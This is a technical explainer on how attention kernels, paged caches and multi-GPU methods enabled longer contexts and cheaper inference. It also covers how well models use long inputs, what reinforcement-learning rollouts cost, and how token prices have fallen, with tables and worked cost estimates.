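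Benchmarks of finished hybrids are weak evidence about attention, because the models being compared differ in many other ways. In DeepSeek's tests, Kimi K3, whose layers mostly use linear attention, solved 88.3% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, about the same as Claude Opus 5 with 89.1%. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, K3 solved 12.6% and Opus 5 solved 51.8%.

### New designs need new kernels and caches

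PagedAttention works best when every token takes the same space in every layer and stays in memory until the request ends. DeepSeek-V4 meets neither condition, because its layers merge tokens at different rates and drop old tokens from the window of recent ones. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a cache in two parts. One part stores merged entries in blocks that each cover a multiple of 128 tokens. Some layers merge every 4 tokens into one entry and others merge every 128, so a block for 128 tokens holds 32 entries or just one. The other part is a fixed area for each request, which holds the recent tokens and those still waiting to be merged. Ordinary attention kernels are built for blocks that all hold the same number of entries, so DeepSeek designed its kernel and cache layout together.

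This dependence on software is central to a dispute about why standard attention lasted so long. In the 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, and that better ideas may lose because they don't. FlashAttention fits this account well, since it sped up standard attention while competing designs still ran on general-purpose code. The gap remains large on new chips such as the B200, where a new design with only a Triton kernel would have to do less than half the work of standard attention to run as fast as FlashAttention-4. Singh gives the older example of the Routing Transformer, which groups similar tokens to avoid computing most scores but loses much of the benefit to the overhead of grouping.

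The opposing view is that this dominance was temporary. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have released large models in which most layers no longer use standard attention. Native Sparse Attention selects blocks that suit the GPU, and its successors share each entry among all heads for the same reason. These methods were designed with the hardware as a constraint from the start, unlike most earlier approximate methods.

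The new models show that standard attention can be replaced, at least in open-weight models. They are weaker evidence against Hooker, whose argument implies that designs that fit the hardware will win. Longer texts also explain part of the change, because at a million tokens even a perfect kernel for standard attention has to read the whole cache for every new token. Linear attention's poor recall is a weakness of the method that no kernel would fix.

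Nobody can observe how good the abandoned designs would have been with kernels as fast as FlashAttention's. DeepSeek and Moonshot could avoid judging their designs on slow code because they have engineers who write their own kernels. A research group without such engineers still has to use slow code to show that its idea is worth the effort of writing a fast kernel, unless AI agents can write the kernel, as they did for Kimi Delta Attention.

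## What faster attention changed in training and context length

FlashAttention makes training faster, or allows longer texts for the same cost, but it does not make the same model any better than standard attention would. Dao and colleagues measured the gains in speed and text length in 2022, on machines with eight A100s.

### Training runs in 2022

With FlashAttention, BERT-large trained on texts of 512 tokens took 17.4 minutes, averaged over ten runs, to predict 72.0% of hidden words correctly. The NVIDIA code that held the record in MLPerf 1.1, an industry speed benchmark, took 20.0 minutes. But NVIDIA's code already had a fused attention kernel that was nearly as fast as FlashAttention at this length, so other differences between the two programs probably account for much of the gain.

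The gains were larger for GPT-2, with texts of 1,024 tokens:

| Training code | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9.5 days | 21.0 days |
| Megatron-LM | 4.7 days | 11.5 days |
| FlashAttention | 2.7 days | 6.9 days |

All three programs reached the same perplexity to within 0.1. FlashAttention was 1.7 times as fast as Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's library for training large models, which is the fairer comparison. It was three times as fast as Hugging Face's general-purpose library, but much of that gain was unrelated to FlashAttention, since Megatron-LM alone roughly halved the time.

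Dao and colleagues then used some of the time saved to train GPT-2 small on longer texts:

| Training code | Context length | Training time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 1,024 | 4.7 days | 18.2 |
| FlashAttention | 1,024 | 2.7 days | 18.2 |
| FlashAttention | 2,048 | 3.0 days | 17.6 |
| FlashAttention | 4,096 | 3.6 days | 17.5 |

The model with four times the context still finished training a day sooner than Megatron's. Nearly all of the improvement in perplexity came from the first doubling of context length. Some of the improvement may not come from using distant text. The first tokens in each window are harder to predict because they have little text before them, and they make up a smaller share of a longer window.

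Longer inputs also helped RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, classify documents. On discharge summaries from intensive care, its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) rose from 52.8 with 512 tokens to 57.1 with 16,384, although it dipped to 50.7 with 1,024. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the score rose from 72.2 to 80.7 with 8,192 tokens, then fell to 79.2 with 16,384. Documents in each collection averaged fewer than 2,400 tokens, so the longest inputs mattered only for a minority of them.

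Path-X is the clearest case of a new ability. The model receives a 128 × 128 image one pixel at a time, as 16,384 tokens, and has to decide whether a path connects two points. Earlier transformers had run out of memory or done no better than chance. With FlashAttention, a transformer got 61.4% right. Block-sparse FlashAttention scored 63.1% on Path-256, which has 65,536 pixels but relatively shorter paths. Both scores are only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing.

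### Why the gain depends on length

Most of a layer's arithmetic is multiplication by weights, which takes the same time per token regardless of the text's length. Attention's arithmetic per token grows with the number of earlier tokens, so a faster attention kernel matters more for longer texts.

Let h be the hidden size. The matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and the one that combines the heads' outputs, have h² weights each. A feed-forward network of the usual shape has 8h². Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition per token, so

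work on the weights, per token = 2 × (4h² + 8h²) = 24h²

In attention, all the heads together need 2h operations to score one earlier token and 2h more to add its value to the average. With causal masking, where tokens attend only to themselves and earlier ones, the average token in a text of N tokens has about N/2 to attend to:

attention, per token = 4h × N/2 = 2Nh

The ratio of attention to the rest of the layer is therefore

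2Nh / 24h² = N / 12h

For a hidden size of 4,096, this gives:

| Context length | Attention relative to the rest | Attention's share of the layer's arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 4% | 4% |
| 8,192 | 17% | 14% |
| 32,768 | 67% | 40% |
| 131,072 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 1,048,576 | 21 times | 96% |

If training time were proportional to the number of arithmetic operations, an attention kernel twice as fast would shorten training by 2% at a context length of 2,048 tokens and by 36% at 131,072. In wider models, attention needs a longer context to equal the computation in the rest of the layer, about 197,000 tokens for a hidden size of 16,384. Attention takes a larger share in models that activate only some of their feed-forward weights for each token, because these models do less other computation.

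However, attention can take a larger share of the running time than of the arithmetic. GPT-2 small has a hidden size of 768, and at 1,024 tokens attention accounts for at most 18% of the arithmetic in its layers, even if the software also computes the masked half of the matrix. Yet FlashAttention cut Megatron's training time for this model by 43%. Unless the rest of Megatron's code was also much slower, standard attention's share of the time must have been more than twice its share of the arithmetic, because the GPU spent so long moving the attention matrix.

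Attention takes a larger share of the running time than of the arithmetic, and FlashAttention narrows this gap but doesn't close it. In a model with a hidden size of 4,096 and a sequence of 8,192 tokens, attention accounts for 14% of the arithmetic. On an H100, if ordinary matrix multiplication runs at 85% utilisation, attention would take 29% of the time at FlashAttention-2's 35% utilisation and 16% at FlashAttention-3's 75%. Counts of matrix arithmetic also leave out exponentials and shared-memory traffic, which Zadouri and colleagues estimate can take 25 to 60% longer than attention's matrix multiplications on the B200.

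### From thousands of tokens to a million

GPT-2 had a context length of 1,024 tokens in 2019, and Meta's OPT had 2,048 in 2022. In February 2024, Google introduced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take up to a million tokens, according to TechTarget's *What Google Gemini AI updates mean for software developers*.

A million tokens is now the usual maximum for leading models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists 1 million, and its *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans* lists the same for the cheaper Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. According to Google's *Long context*, many Gemini models take 1 million or more. AI Toolbox (2026), a software vendor's guide, puts the Gemini 4 models at 1,048,576. Among open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4 handles a million tokens, while Google DeepMind's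 *Gemma 4 31B* lists up to 256,000.

Users do not always get the full context length a model can accept. In the Gemini app, people without a paid plan have a window of 32,000 tokens, according to AI Toolbox. OpenAI doubles the input price of a GPT-6 Astra request with more than 272,000 input tokens.

FlashAttention contributed to this growth mainly by removing the memory limit on a single GPU. At 1,048,576 tokens, one head's attention matrix would take 2.2 TB in 16-bit numbers, more than eleven times the B200's memory. The method of computing attention without storing that matrix deserves more credit than the FlashAttention program. Rabe and Staats had already used it to process a million tokens on one TPU, and Google trains Gemini on TPUs, which cannot run FlashAttention's CUDA code. On NVIDIA's GPUs, FlashAttention made the method fast enough for routine training. The arithmetic still grows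 with the square of the context length. For a model with 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096, attention over a million tokens would take one B200 three minutes at FlashAttention-4's top speed.

Training on such long texts also takes more memory than one GPU has, even without the attention matrix. For the same model, the inputs to each layer alone take up 275 GB for a million tokens. Dao and colleagues had suggested extending their analysis to transfers between GPUs, and in 2023 Hao Liu, Matei Zaharia and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley proposed Ring Attention. Each GPU keeps the queries for its own part of the text. Blocks of keys and values pass around a ring of GPUs, and each GPU merges the results with online softmax, as FlashAttention does within one chip.

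The transfers cost little time if they finish while the GPU is still computing. Suppose that each GPU holds c tokens. Without masking, computing attention between its queries and one visiting block takes 4c²h operations, and passing the block on moves 4ch bytes. Communication therefore stays hidden when

c > arithmetic rate / connection speed

For H100s connected at 50 GB/s, c, the number of tokens on each GPU, has to be at least about 20,000. Spreading a million tokens over 32 GPUs gives each one 32,768, which is enough. With causal masking, however, GPUs that hold the start of the text do much less computation than those that hold the end. Striped Attention evens out the work by giving every GPU tokens from all parts of the text. DeepSpeed-Ulysses instead rearranges the data so that each GPU computes some of the heads for the whole text, which limits the number of GPUs to the number of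 heads.

A model may fail to understand a long text even when the text fits in memory. Attention by itself ignores word order, so models need a way to encode each token's position. GPT-2 learned a separate vector for each of its 1,024 positions and had none for later ones. Dao and colleagues ran into the same problem in 2022, so they repeated RoBERTa's position vectors to cover longer documents and, for Path-X, stretched the vectors a model had learned from smaller images.

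Most later models use rotary encodings, which turn each query and key by angles proportional to its position, so position affects a score only through the distance between two tokens. The software can calculate these angles for any position, but models do badly at distances that didn't occur in training. In 2023, researchers at Meta divided all positions by 16, which fit 32,768 tokens into the 2,048-position range Llama was trained on. The model then needed only about 1,000 more training steps to adapt.

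Models also need long texts to learn from. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens with a context of 8,192 tokens, then raised the context to 128,000 in six stages, using another 800 billion tokens. The N/12h formula shows why the long texts came later. With this model's hidden size of 16,384, attention adds 4% to the rest of the arithmetic at 8,192 tokens and 67% at 131,072, so using long texts throughout would have required far more computation.

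Long training windows can also hurt performance. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that lengthening the pretraining window first improved next-token prediction and then worsened it, and that performance on multiple-choice questions followed the same pattern. Performance stopped improving or began to fall when the window was roughly 15 to 32 times the average length of the test texts. The relationship is approximate, but it is another reason to leave the longest texts until late in training.

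FlashAttention and splitting the text between GPUs mainly determine how much text a developer can afford to process at once. The model also needs suitable position encodings and training data to use that text, and a faster kernel would not replace them. No experiment has separated these contributions for the leading models, whose makers publish little about their training.

### How well models use long inputs

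Google Cloud's *Long context* advertises "near-perfect retrieval (>99%)" for Gemini's million-token window. That is plausible for finding one distinctive sentence, but scores on harder tests are much lower.

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on retrieval, reasoning, code and other tasks at lengths from 8,000 tokens to a million. It averaged each model's results over lengths up to 128,000 tokens, and again over lengths up to a million, giving long texts more weight. For the typical model, the second average was 24.3% lower than the first. The drop was only 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning. Both averages include a component that did not vary with length, so these figures understate how much the length-dependent results fell.

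Part of the decline occurred because Huang and colleagues cut the middle out of any text that was too long for a model, so models with short windows never received some of the information. Gemini 3.1 Pro is less affected by this because it accepts a million tokens. In a retrieval test with eight related items hidden in the text, its average score still fell from 85.0 to 49.7 when the longer texts were included. Yet it scored 98.3 at learning a classification task from examples in the prompt, even with texts of up to a million tokens. Long windows can therefore be very useful for some tasks and unreliable for others.

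Rankings also changed with context length. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first on contexts up to 128,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on contexts up to a million. Performance generally fell less with length for reasoning models than for models that answered directly, but the two groups also differ in training, so this doesn't show that reasoning itself helps.

Scores decline similarly on questions that draw on many documents. In *CorpusQA* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2 with 128,000 tokens and 50.7 with a million. It was still well ahead of the two other models tested at that length, one of which scored 11.6.

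How well a model handles a long text depends on the task as well as the length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on synthetic texts of 128,000 tokens, well within the limits of leading models. Several did well on the basic tasks, but all did far worse as the tasks became more demanding.

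Models sometimes perform better with less text. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test in which models build web pages over a long conversation, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 42.0 to 47.8 when the token limit fell from 30,000 to 10,000. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed better in long conversations, so the weakness was partly specific to certain models.

All of these tests used models that have since been replaced, and the newest models may do better. In these results, though, ability did not grow in step with the context window. A longer window makes some tasks possible, such as answering questions about a whole code repository in one request, but a buyer can infer little from window length about how accurate the answers will be.

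### Generating text during training

Reasoning models depend on fast decoding in training as well as in use, because reinforcement learning trains them on their own answers. The model writes a batch of answers, in a phase researchers call a rollout, and a program or another model scores them. The training code then updates the model to make the better answers more likely, and the updated model writes a new batch.

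*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) identifies token-by-token decode as the main bottleneck, since scoring and training can process a finished answer in parallel. If a decode step takes 20 milliseconds, an answer of 16,384 tokens takes five and a half minutes, and using more GPUs to generate other answers doesn't shorten that time. FlashAttention speeds up the training pass that follows, but the speed of the rollout, when the model generates its answers, depends on the serving engine. *SortedRL* (2026) notes that memory bandwidth limits rollouts as it does ordinary serving.

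The share of each training step spent generating answers depends largely on how long the answers are. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports 49% with fairly short answers and 58% with long chains of reasoning. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports an average of 64% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers were limited to 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% when the limit was 32,000 or higher.

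*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports the compute used by a small project that adapted existing models to Cantonese. In the main reinforcement learning stage, generation took 81% of the time for a model with 8 billion weights and 87% for one with 30 billion. That stage used 1,697 GPU-hours, five times as many as the project's other training stages combined. An earlier reinforcement learning stage that used less compute spent only 37% and 23% of its time on generation, respectively, so reinforcement learning does not always require long rollouts.

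A few very long answers cause much of the delay. In one step with Llama 3.1 8B, *EfficientRollout* found that 99% of the answers were complete after 30 seconds, but the last took 123 seconds. For the final three-quarters of the rollout, the GPUs worked on the remaining 1% of answers in inefficiently small batches. In *History Rhymes*, the GPU that finished first was idle for about 76% of the rollout.

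PagedAttention suits this work well because nobody knows the lengths in advance and the model usually writes several answers to each problem, which can share the prompt's blocks. In a common method called group relative policy optimization, each answer's learning signal is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, all the signals are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Efficient generation lets researchers try more answers per problem, but choosing problems of suitable difficulty can save as much computation as a faster engine.

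A faster engine speeds up only the generation phase of a reinforcement learning step, so the other phases limit the overall gain. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) tested a method in which a quick draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. Generation, which had taken 65 to 72% of each step, became 1.54 and 1.77 times as fast in two experiments, but the full steps became only 1.35 and 1.41 times as fast. Accuracy followed the same course with and without the method.

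Some systems avoid waiting for long answers by starting the next phase of training before those answers are complete. The model then learns partly from answers written by an older version of itself, which can slow or distort learning. Rounding differences between the training code and the serving engine can do the same. Faster steps therefore don't always make a model cheaper to train, because training may need more of them. Gholipour and colleagues compared 80 methods for more efficient rollouts, of which only 12 were reported to both speed up generation and reduce the amount of generation needed for learning.

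## What a token costs to serve, and why it has fallen

An operator pays for a GPU by the hour, however many tokens it generates. Serving software lowers the cost of each token mainly by helping the GPU generate more of them per hour.

### A cost model for one GPU

A decode step takes at least as long as the GPU needs to read the weights and every request's cache. From that time, two lines give a first estimate of the cost:

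tokens per second = requests / seconds per step

cost per token = hourly price of the GPU / (3,600 × tokens per second)

This example again uses OPT-13B on a 40 GB A100. The model's weights take up 26 GB, the GPU's memory bandwidth is 1.555 TB/s, and each request is 500 tokens long. We assume that the GPU rents for $2 an hour.

| Requests at once | Tokens per second | Cost per million output tokens |
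|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | $9.44 |
| 7, with 2,048 slots reserved for each | 377 | $1.47 |
| 30, with 16-token blocks | 1,220 | $0.46 |

On this estimate PagedAttention lowers the cost by 69%. A different rental price would change the dollar figures but not that percentage.

At $2 an hour, reading a petabyte of memory on the A100 costs 36 cents. Each token requires reading its own request's 0.41 GB cache, plus an equal share of the 26 GB of model weights, which are read once for the whole batch. That comes to 4.1 GB per token with seven requests and 1.3 GB with 30. A larger batch can't reduce the total below the 0.41 GB for the cache, which costs $0.15 per million tokens, so once the batch is large, further savings have to come from a smaller cache, faster memory or a cheaper GPU.

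Long requests cost more per token because each has a larger cache to read and fewer of them fit in memory to share each read of the weights. If each request holds 2,000 tokens, only seven fit even with paging, and the cost rises to $1.91 per million tokens, about four times the cost at 500 tokens per request.

### What the model leaves out

The cost model ignores prefill. Processing a prompt token through OPT-13B takes 26 billion operations, so an A100 running at half its peak rate can process 6,000 prompt tokens per second, at a cost of $0.09 per million. Output from the batch of 30 costs five times as much. *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize*, a forum post based on 1,752 price listings from 44 vendors, reports a similar gap, with output priced at 3.74 times input on average.

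The model also assumes that the GPU reads memory at its full rated speed, which is far from true with very small batches. *InferenceX Articles*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the example of GLM-5, an open-weight model that reads about 42 GB of weights per token in 8-bit form. Eight B200s together can read 64 TB/s, enough for about 1,500 tokens per second for a single user, but ordinary engines reached at most 136. They run decode as thousands of separate kernels, and the time spent starting and stopping them is a significant share of the total when the batch is small. TileRT, an engine that compiles all of decode into one kernel, reached 494 tokens per second.

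Users also want their answers quickly, but serving each user faster reduces a GPU's total throughput. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the throughput of each GPU from about 5,900 to 200, which made each token about 30 times as expensive. Some providers let users pay for more speed. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes a "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6 that was roughly 2.5 times as fast for 6 to 12 times the price. A cost per token is therefore hard to interpret unless the speed is also given.

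The cost model assumes a full batch at every hour of the day and excludes staff costs, training costs and profit.

### DeepSeek's bill for one day

DeepSeek published figures for serving its V3 and R1 models from noon on 27 February to noon on 28 February 2025. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the service ran on an average of 226.75 machines with eight H800 GPUs each. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, serving the models cost $87,072 for the day. They processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens.

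DeepSeek also reported that each machine averaged 73,700 input tokens per second in prefill or 14,800 output tokens per second in decode. At $16 an hour per machine, input cost $0.06 per million tokens and output cost $0.30. For the day's token totals, that comes to $36,700 for prefill and $50,400 for decode. The sum is within 0.1% of the stated bill, so the averages must already include quiet periods on the machines in use. DeepSeek reduced these quiet periods by moving machines to research and training at night.

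At the same price per GPU-hour, an output token from DeepSeek therefore cost about a third less than the estimate for OPT-13B, even though DeepSeek's models have fifty times as many weights and their output tokens had an average context of 4,989 tokens instead of 500. DeepSeek used H800 chips, which are faster than the A100s in the OPT-13B estimate. Its models also activate only some of their weights for each token and store about a twelfth as many cache bytes per token as OPT-13B, even in 16-bit numbers.

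The bandwidth formula underestimates the cost of this service. Users received 20 to 22 tokens per second, or one about every 48 milliseconds. An H800 reads memory at 3.35 TB/s, so it could read all 80 GB of its memory twice in that time. At least half of each step must have gone to something other than reading memory, probably largely to communication between the GPUs that share the model.

Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, a vendor's copy of DeepSeek's text, adds that charging R1's prices for every token would have brought in $562,027, for a profit of 545% on cost. DeepSeek's actual revenue was lower, because V3 was cheaper than R1 and many users paid nothing. The cost figure also includes only GPU rental.

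### Costs by chip and engine

SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark, InferenceX, which tests open models with several engines on nearly a thousand GPUs and converts the results into costs using its own estimates of hardware ownership costs. For DeepSeek R1 at 54 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* gives $0.59 per million input and output tokens combined on H100s, and $0.082 on the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs with fast links between them. DeepSeek's own cost, counted the same way but excluding input that came from a cache, is $0.20 per million. The two sources roughly agree, since DeepSeek's cost is a third of the H100 figure but its service is less than half as fast.

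Which chip is cheapest depends on the speed users expect. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* compares chips at 200 tokens per second per user, using July 2026 costs. The table shows its results for prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. The B200 figures are calculated from the percentages it gives for the other chips.

| Model | B200 | B300 | GB200 rack | GB300 rack | AMD MI355X |
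|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about $2.14 | $1.41 | $5.92 | $2.10 | too slow |
| MiniMax M3 | about $0.13 | $0.16 | too slow | $0.49 | $0.40 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | about $0.11 | $0.12 | $0.55 | $0.60 | too slow |

At this speed the large racks are mostly more expensive than ordinary eight-GPU servers. Patel and colleagues saw the same reversal with DeepSeek R1. At 60 tokens per second per user, each GPU in a GB200 rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200. At 130 tokens per second, the advantage was nearly gone because the small batches no longer needed more than eight GPUs. Software differences also affect the table. For MiniMax M3 and Qwen3.5, the rack results that came out more expensive used 8-bit numbers, while the B200 results used 4-bit numbers.

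Such benchmarks also let outsiders roughly estimate profit margins. The cloud company Crusoe charged $1.35 per million input tokens and $5.40 per million output tokens for DeepSeek R1. Patel and colleagues estimate that its costs were at most $0.226 and $2.955. At those costs, its gross margins would be 83% and 45%. They assume Crusoe used H200s with the latest techniques, and they leave out idle time. Their upper limit for the cost of output is ten times what DeepSeek's figures imply. Crusoe's service was faster, but a gap that wide shows how much such estimates depend on their assumptions.

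### Why cached input is cheaper

Cached input is cheaper because the engine skips its prefill. According to Atlas Cloud, DeepSeek's price for R1 is $0.55 per million input tokens, or $0.14 per million for cached tokens. On the day DeepSeek described, 56.3% of the input came from a cache on disk.

If those cache hits had cost nothing, the $36,700 spent on prefill would work out to $0.14 per million for the other 266 billion tokens. DeepSeek therefore charged about as much for a cached token as it spent processing a new one. The discount passes on part of the saving and encourages customers to keep the openings of their prompts unchanged, which makes more of their input reusable.

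For agents, the discount matters more than any other price. The earlier example of an agent that takes 50 steps sends 1,725,000 input tokens in total, of which only 49,200 are new to the engine, and writes 10,000. The stated revenue implies that R1's output cost $2.19 per million. The bill is then:

| | Without the discount | With it |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $0.95 | $0.03 |
| Cached input | – | $0.23 |
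| Output | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Total | $0.97 | $0.28 |

The engine's prefill work falls 35-fold, but the customer's bill falls only 3.4-fold, and cached input makes up more than four-fifths of the remaining bill. SemiAnalysis has recorded real sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Half of the requests had more than 140,000 input tokens, and a perfect cache could have supplied 99.2% of the median request's input.

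For Qwen3.5 on the B300, SemiAnalysis puts the cost of a workload built from such sessions at $0.019 per million tokens, compared with $0.119 for the single prompts in the table. Caching probably explains most of that difference. The forum post found that only about one listing in five offered a discount for caching, and that those discounts saved 66% on average.

### How fast prices have fallen

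The price of the same ability has fallen much faster than the price of the same tier of model. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. It also finds that the price of an economy model halves every 1.10 years (a 1.9-fold fall per year) and that of a mid-tier model every 1.55 years (1.6-fold). These yearly rates don't account for improvements in the models, and an economy model of 2026 is far better than one of 2023.

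In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), the research institute Epoch AI tracked the price of a fixed level of ability. It used well-known models' scores on six benchmarks as thresholds, then followed the price per token of the cheapest later models that scored at least as well. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12. Epoch's fitted trend for matching GPT-4's score is a 40-fold fall in price per year, although the first and last prices alone give a 27-fold fall per year.

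Across the milestones, the rate of decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year. The fastest falls were in the last year of the data, and Epoch AI doubts whether they will continue.

Price per token can mislead when models use different numbers of tokens, because a reasoning model's cheap tokens can add up to an expensive answer. The number of tokens needed for the same result can also fall. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog's summary of another Epoch study, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of a set of university-level mathematics problems in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 at its low setting got the same score with 5 million.

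Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore measured the cost of running a whole benchmark. They took token prices from archived copies of the website Artificial Analysis, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens that each model had used in Epoch's tests. They then fitted

log(cost of the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × (log-odds of the score) + β₂ × time

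so that β₂ gives the change in cost at a constant score. Their main results cover only models that were good value when they appeared, meaning that no earlier model had been both better and cheaper.

| Benchmark | Models | Annual fall in cost | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | All | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Open-weight | 4.6-fold | 2.2 to 9.6 |
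| Mock AIME (mathematics) | All | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | Open-weight | 4.7-fold | 1.9 to 11.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | All | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The programming result is based on 13 data points and is compatible with no fall. Like Epoch, Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell much faster for better models. The cost fell 31-fold per year for the highest range of science scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. They attribute their lower overall rates partly to counting the tokens that models used and partly to starting in 2024, after the first steep price cuts.

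### How much of the fall comes from serving software

Neither study isolates serving software. Gundlach and colleagues come closest, by dividing the fall in price into the effects of competition, cheaper hardware and algorithmic progress. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of the GPUs. If prices fall faster across all models than across open-weight ones, they attribute the difference to competition reducing profit margins. That difference is small for science (5.3 for all models against 4.6 for open-weight models) and large for mathematics (11.7 against 4.7). They then subtract the falling cost of hardware and call the rest, about threefold per year, algorithmic progress.

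The threefold figure is uncertain. For science, the interval runs from 1.5 to 6.8. If the sample includes all open-weight models, instead of only those that were good value, the estimate falls to 0.85, which would mean no progress. The adjustment for hardware is also slightly too large because it treats a 30% improvement in performance per dollar as a 30% fall in cost. Correcting this would raise the science figure from 3.2 to 3.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still gives the threefold estimate half the weight when combining four measures of efficiency progress.

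The remainder, whatever its exact size, includes the effects of smaller models, better training data, models that activate only some of their weights, and better engines. The investment firm a16z listed further causes in its 2024 post *Welcome to LLMflation*, including training small models on far more text than researchers once thought worthwhile.

The fall in price at one milestone in Epoch's data can be roughly divided among its causes. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021. By September 2024, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B did better on MMLU for $0.08 per million tokens. The smaller model accounts for a factor of about 58 in that 750-fold fall, if cost is proportional to size. Hardware that improves by 30% a year accounts for another factor of two. This leaves a factor of about six for serving software, number formats with fewer bits and lower profit margins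 together. The true division may be quite different, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the $60 was profit.

Kwon and colleagues published PagedAttention in 2023, before Gundlach and colleagues' price data begin. If most hosts had already adopted it by April 2024, its two- to fourfold gain is not part of their threefold annual rate. Serving software could then have contributed to that rate only through later improvements, such as wider use of prefix caching, separate machines for prefill and decode, or 4-bit arithmetic.

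Benchmarks that repeat the same test on the same chip do isolate software. Patel and colleagues ran DeepSeek R1 with successive versions of each engine:

| Chip and engine | Period | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X, SGLang | December 2025 to January 2026 | Almost doubled |
| B200, SGLang | October 2025 to early 2026 | Doubled at some speeds |
| GB200 rack, NVIDIA's engine | Just over a month | 20% higher maximum |
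| H200, NVIDIA's engine | Four months from October 2025 | None |

NVIDIA's own figures are higher. According to DataCenterNews, the company claims that new software made the GB200 up to five times as fast in four months, in tests where users wanted quick responses. The largest gains came on recent chips. On the H200, a version of a 2022 design, the software was already close to the hardware's limit for this test.

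Much of the apparent progress in software therefore comes from adapting it to new chips, as with each version of FlashAttention. The hardware's contribution is just as hard to isolate. Patel and colleagues found that Blackwell racks produced 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar as H100s, depending on the speed users wanted. That gain combines new chips, faster links between them and the use of 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers, none of which would have lowered the price of a token without new kernels and engines.

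It is also hard to separate savings due to the engine from savings due to the model. Multi-token prediction works like the draft-model method for faster rollouts, except that the model drafts the tokens itself. In one of Patel and colleagues' tests, it cut the cost of serving DeepSeek R1 from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens. The engine has to support it, and the developer has to train the model to draft the tokens.

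### Why counts of arithmetic miss FlashAttention

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much computation a given result requires. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) defines algorithmic efficiency this way, and cites the finding that training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy took 97.7% less computation in 2019 than in 2012. If computation is counted in FLOPs, FlashAttention does not count as progress on this measure, because it makes the same operations take less time by raising utilisation.

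Dao reports that, in training a GPT-style model with 2.7 billion weights, each A100 achieved 80 TFLOP/s without FlashAttention and 225 with FlashAttention-2. At those speeds, a training run of 10²¹ FLOP would take about 3,470 GPU-hours without it and 1,230 with it, or $6,900 and $2,500 at $2 per GPU-hour. The FLOP figure is the same for both runs, so it doesn't reflect the saving. A strict count of the operations performed would be higher with FlashAttention, because it recomputes the attention matrix.

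Measures based on prices do include such gains. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues define algorithmic progress as a reduction in the operations needed for a task, but they measure the fall in price that remains after adjusting for hardware and competition. An engine that doubles utilisation lowers that price without reducing the number of operations. Their threefold rate therefore measures falling cost, and the number of operations may have fallen more slowly.

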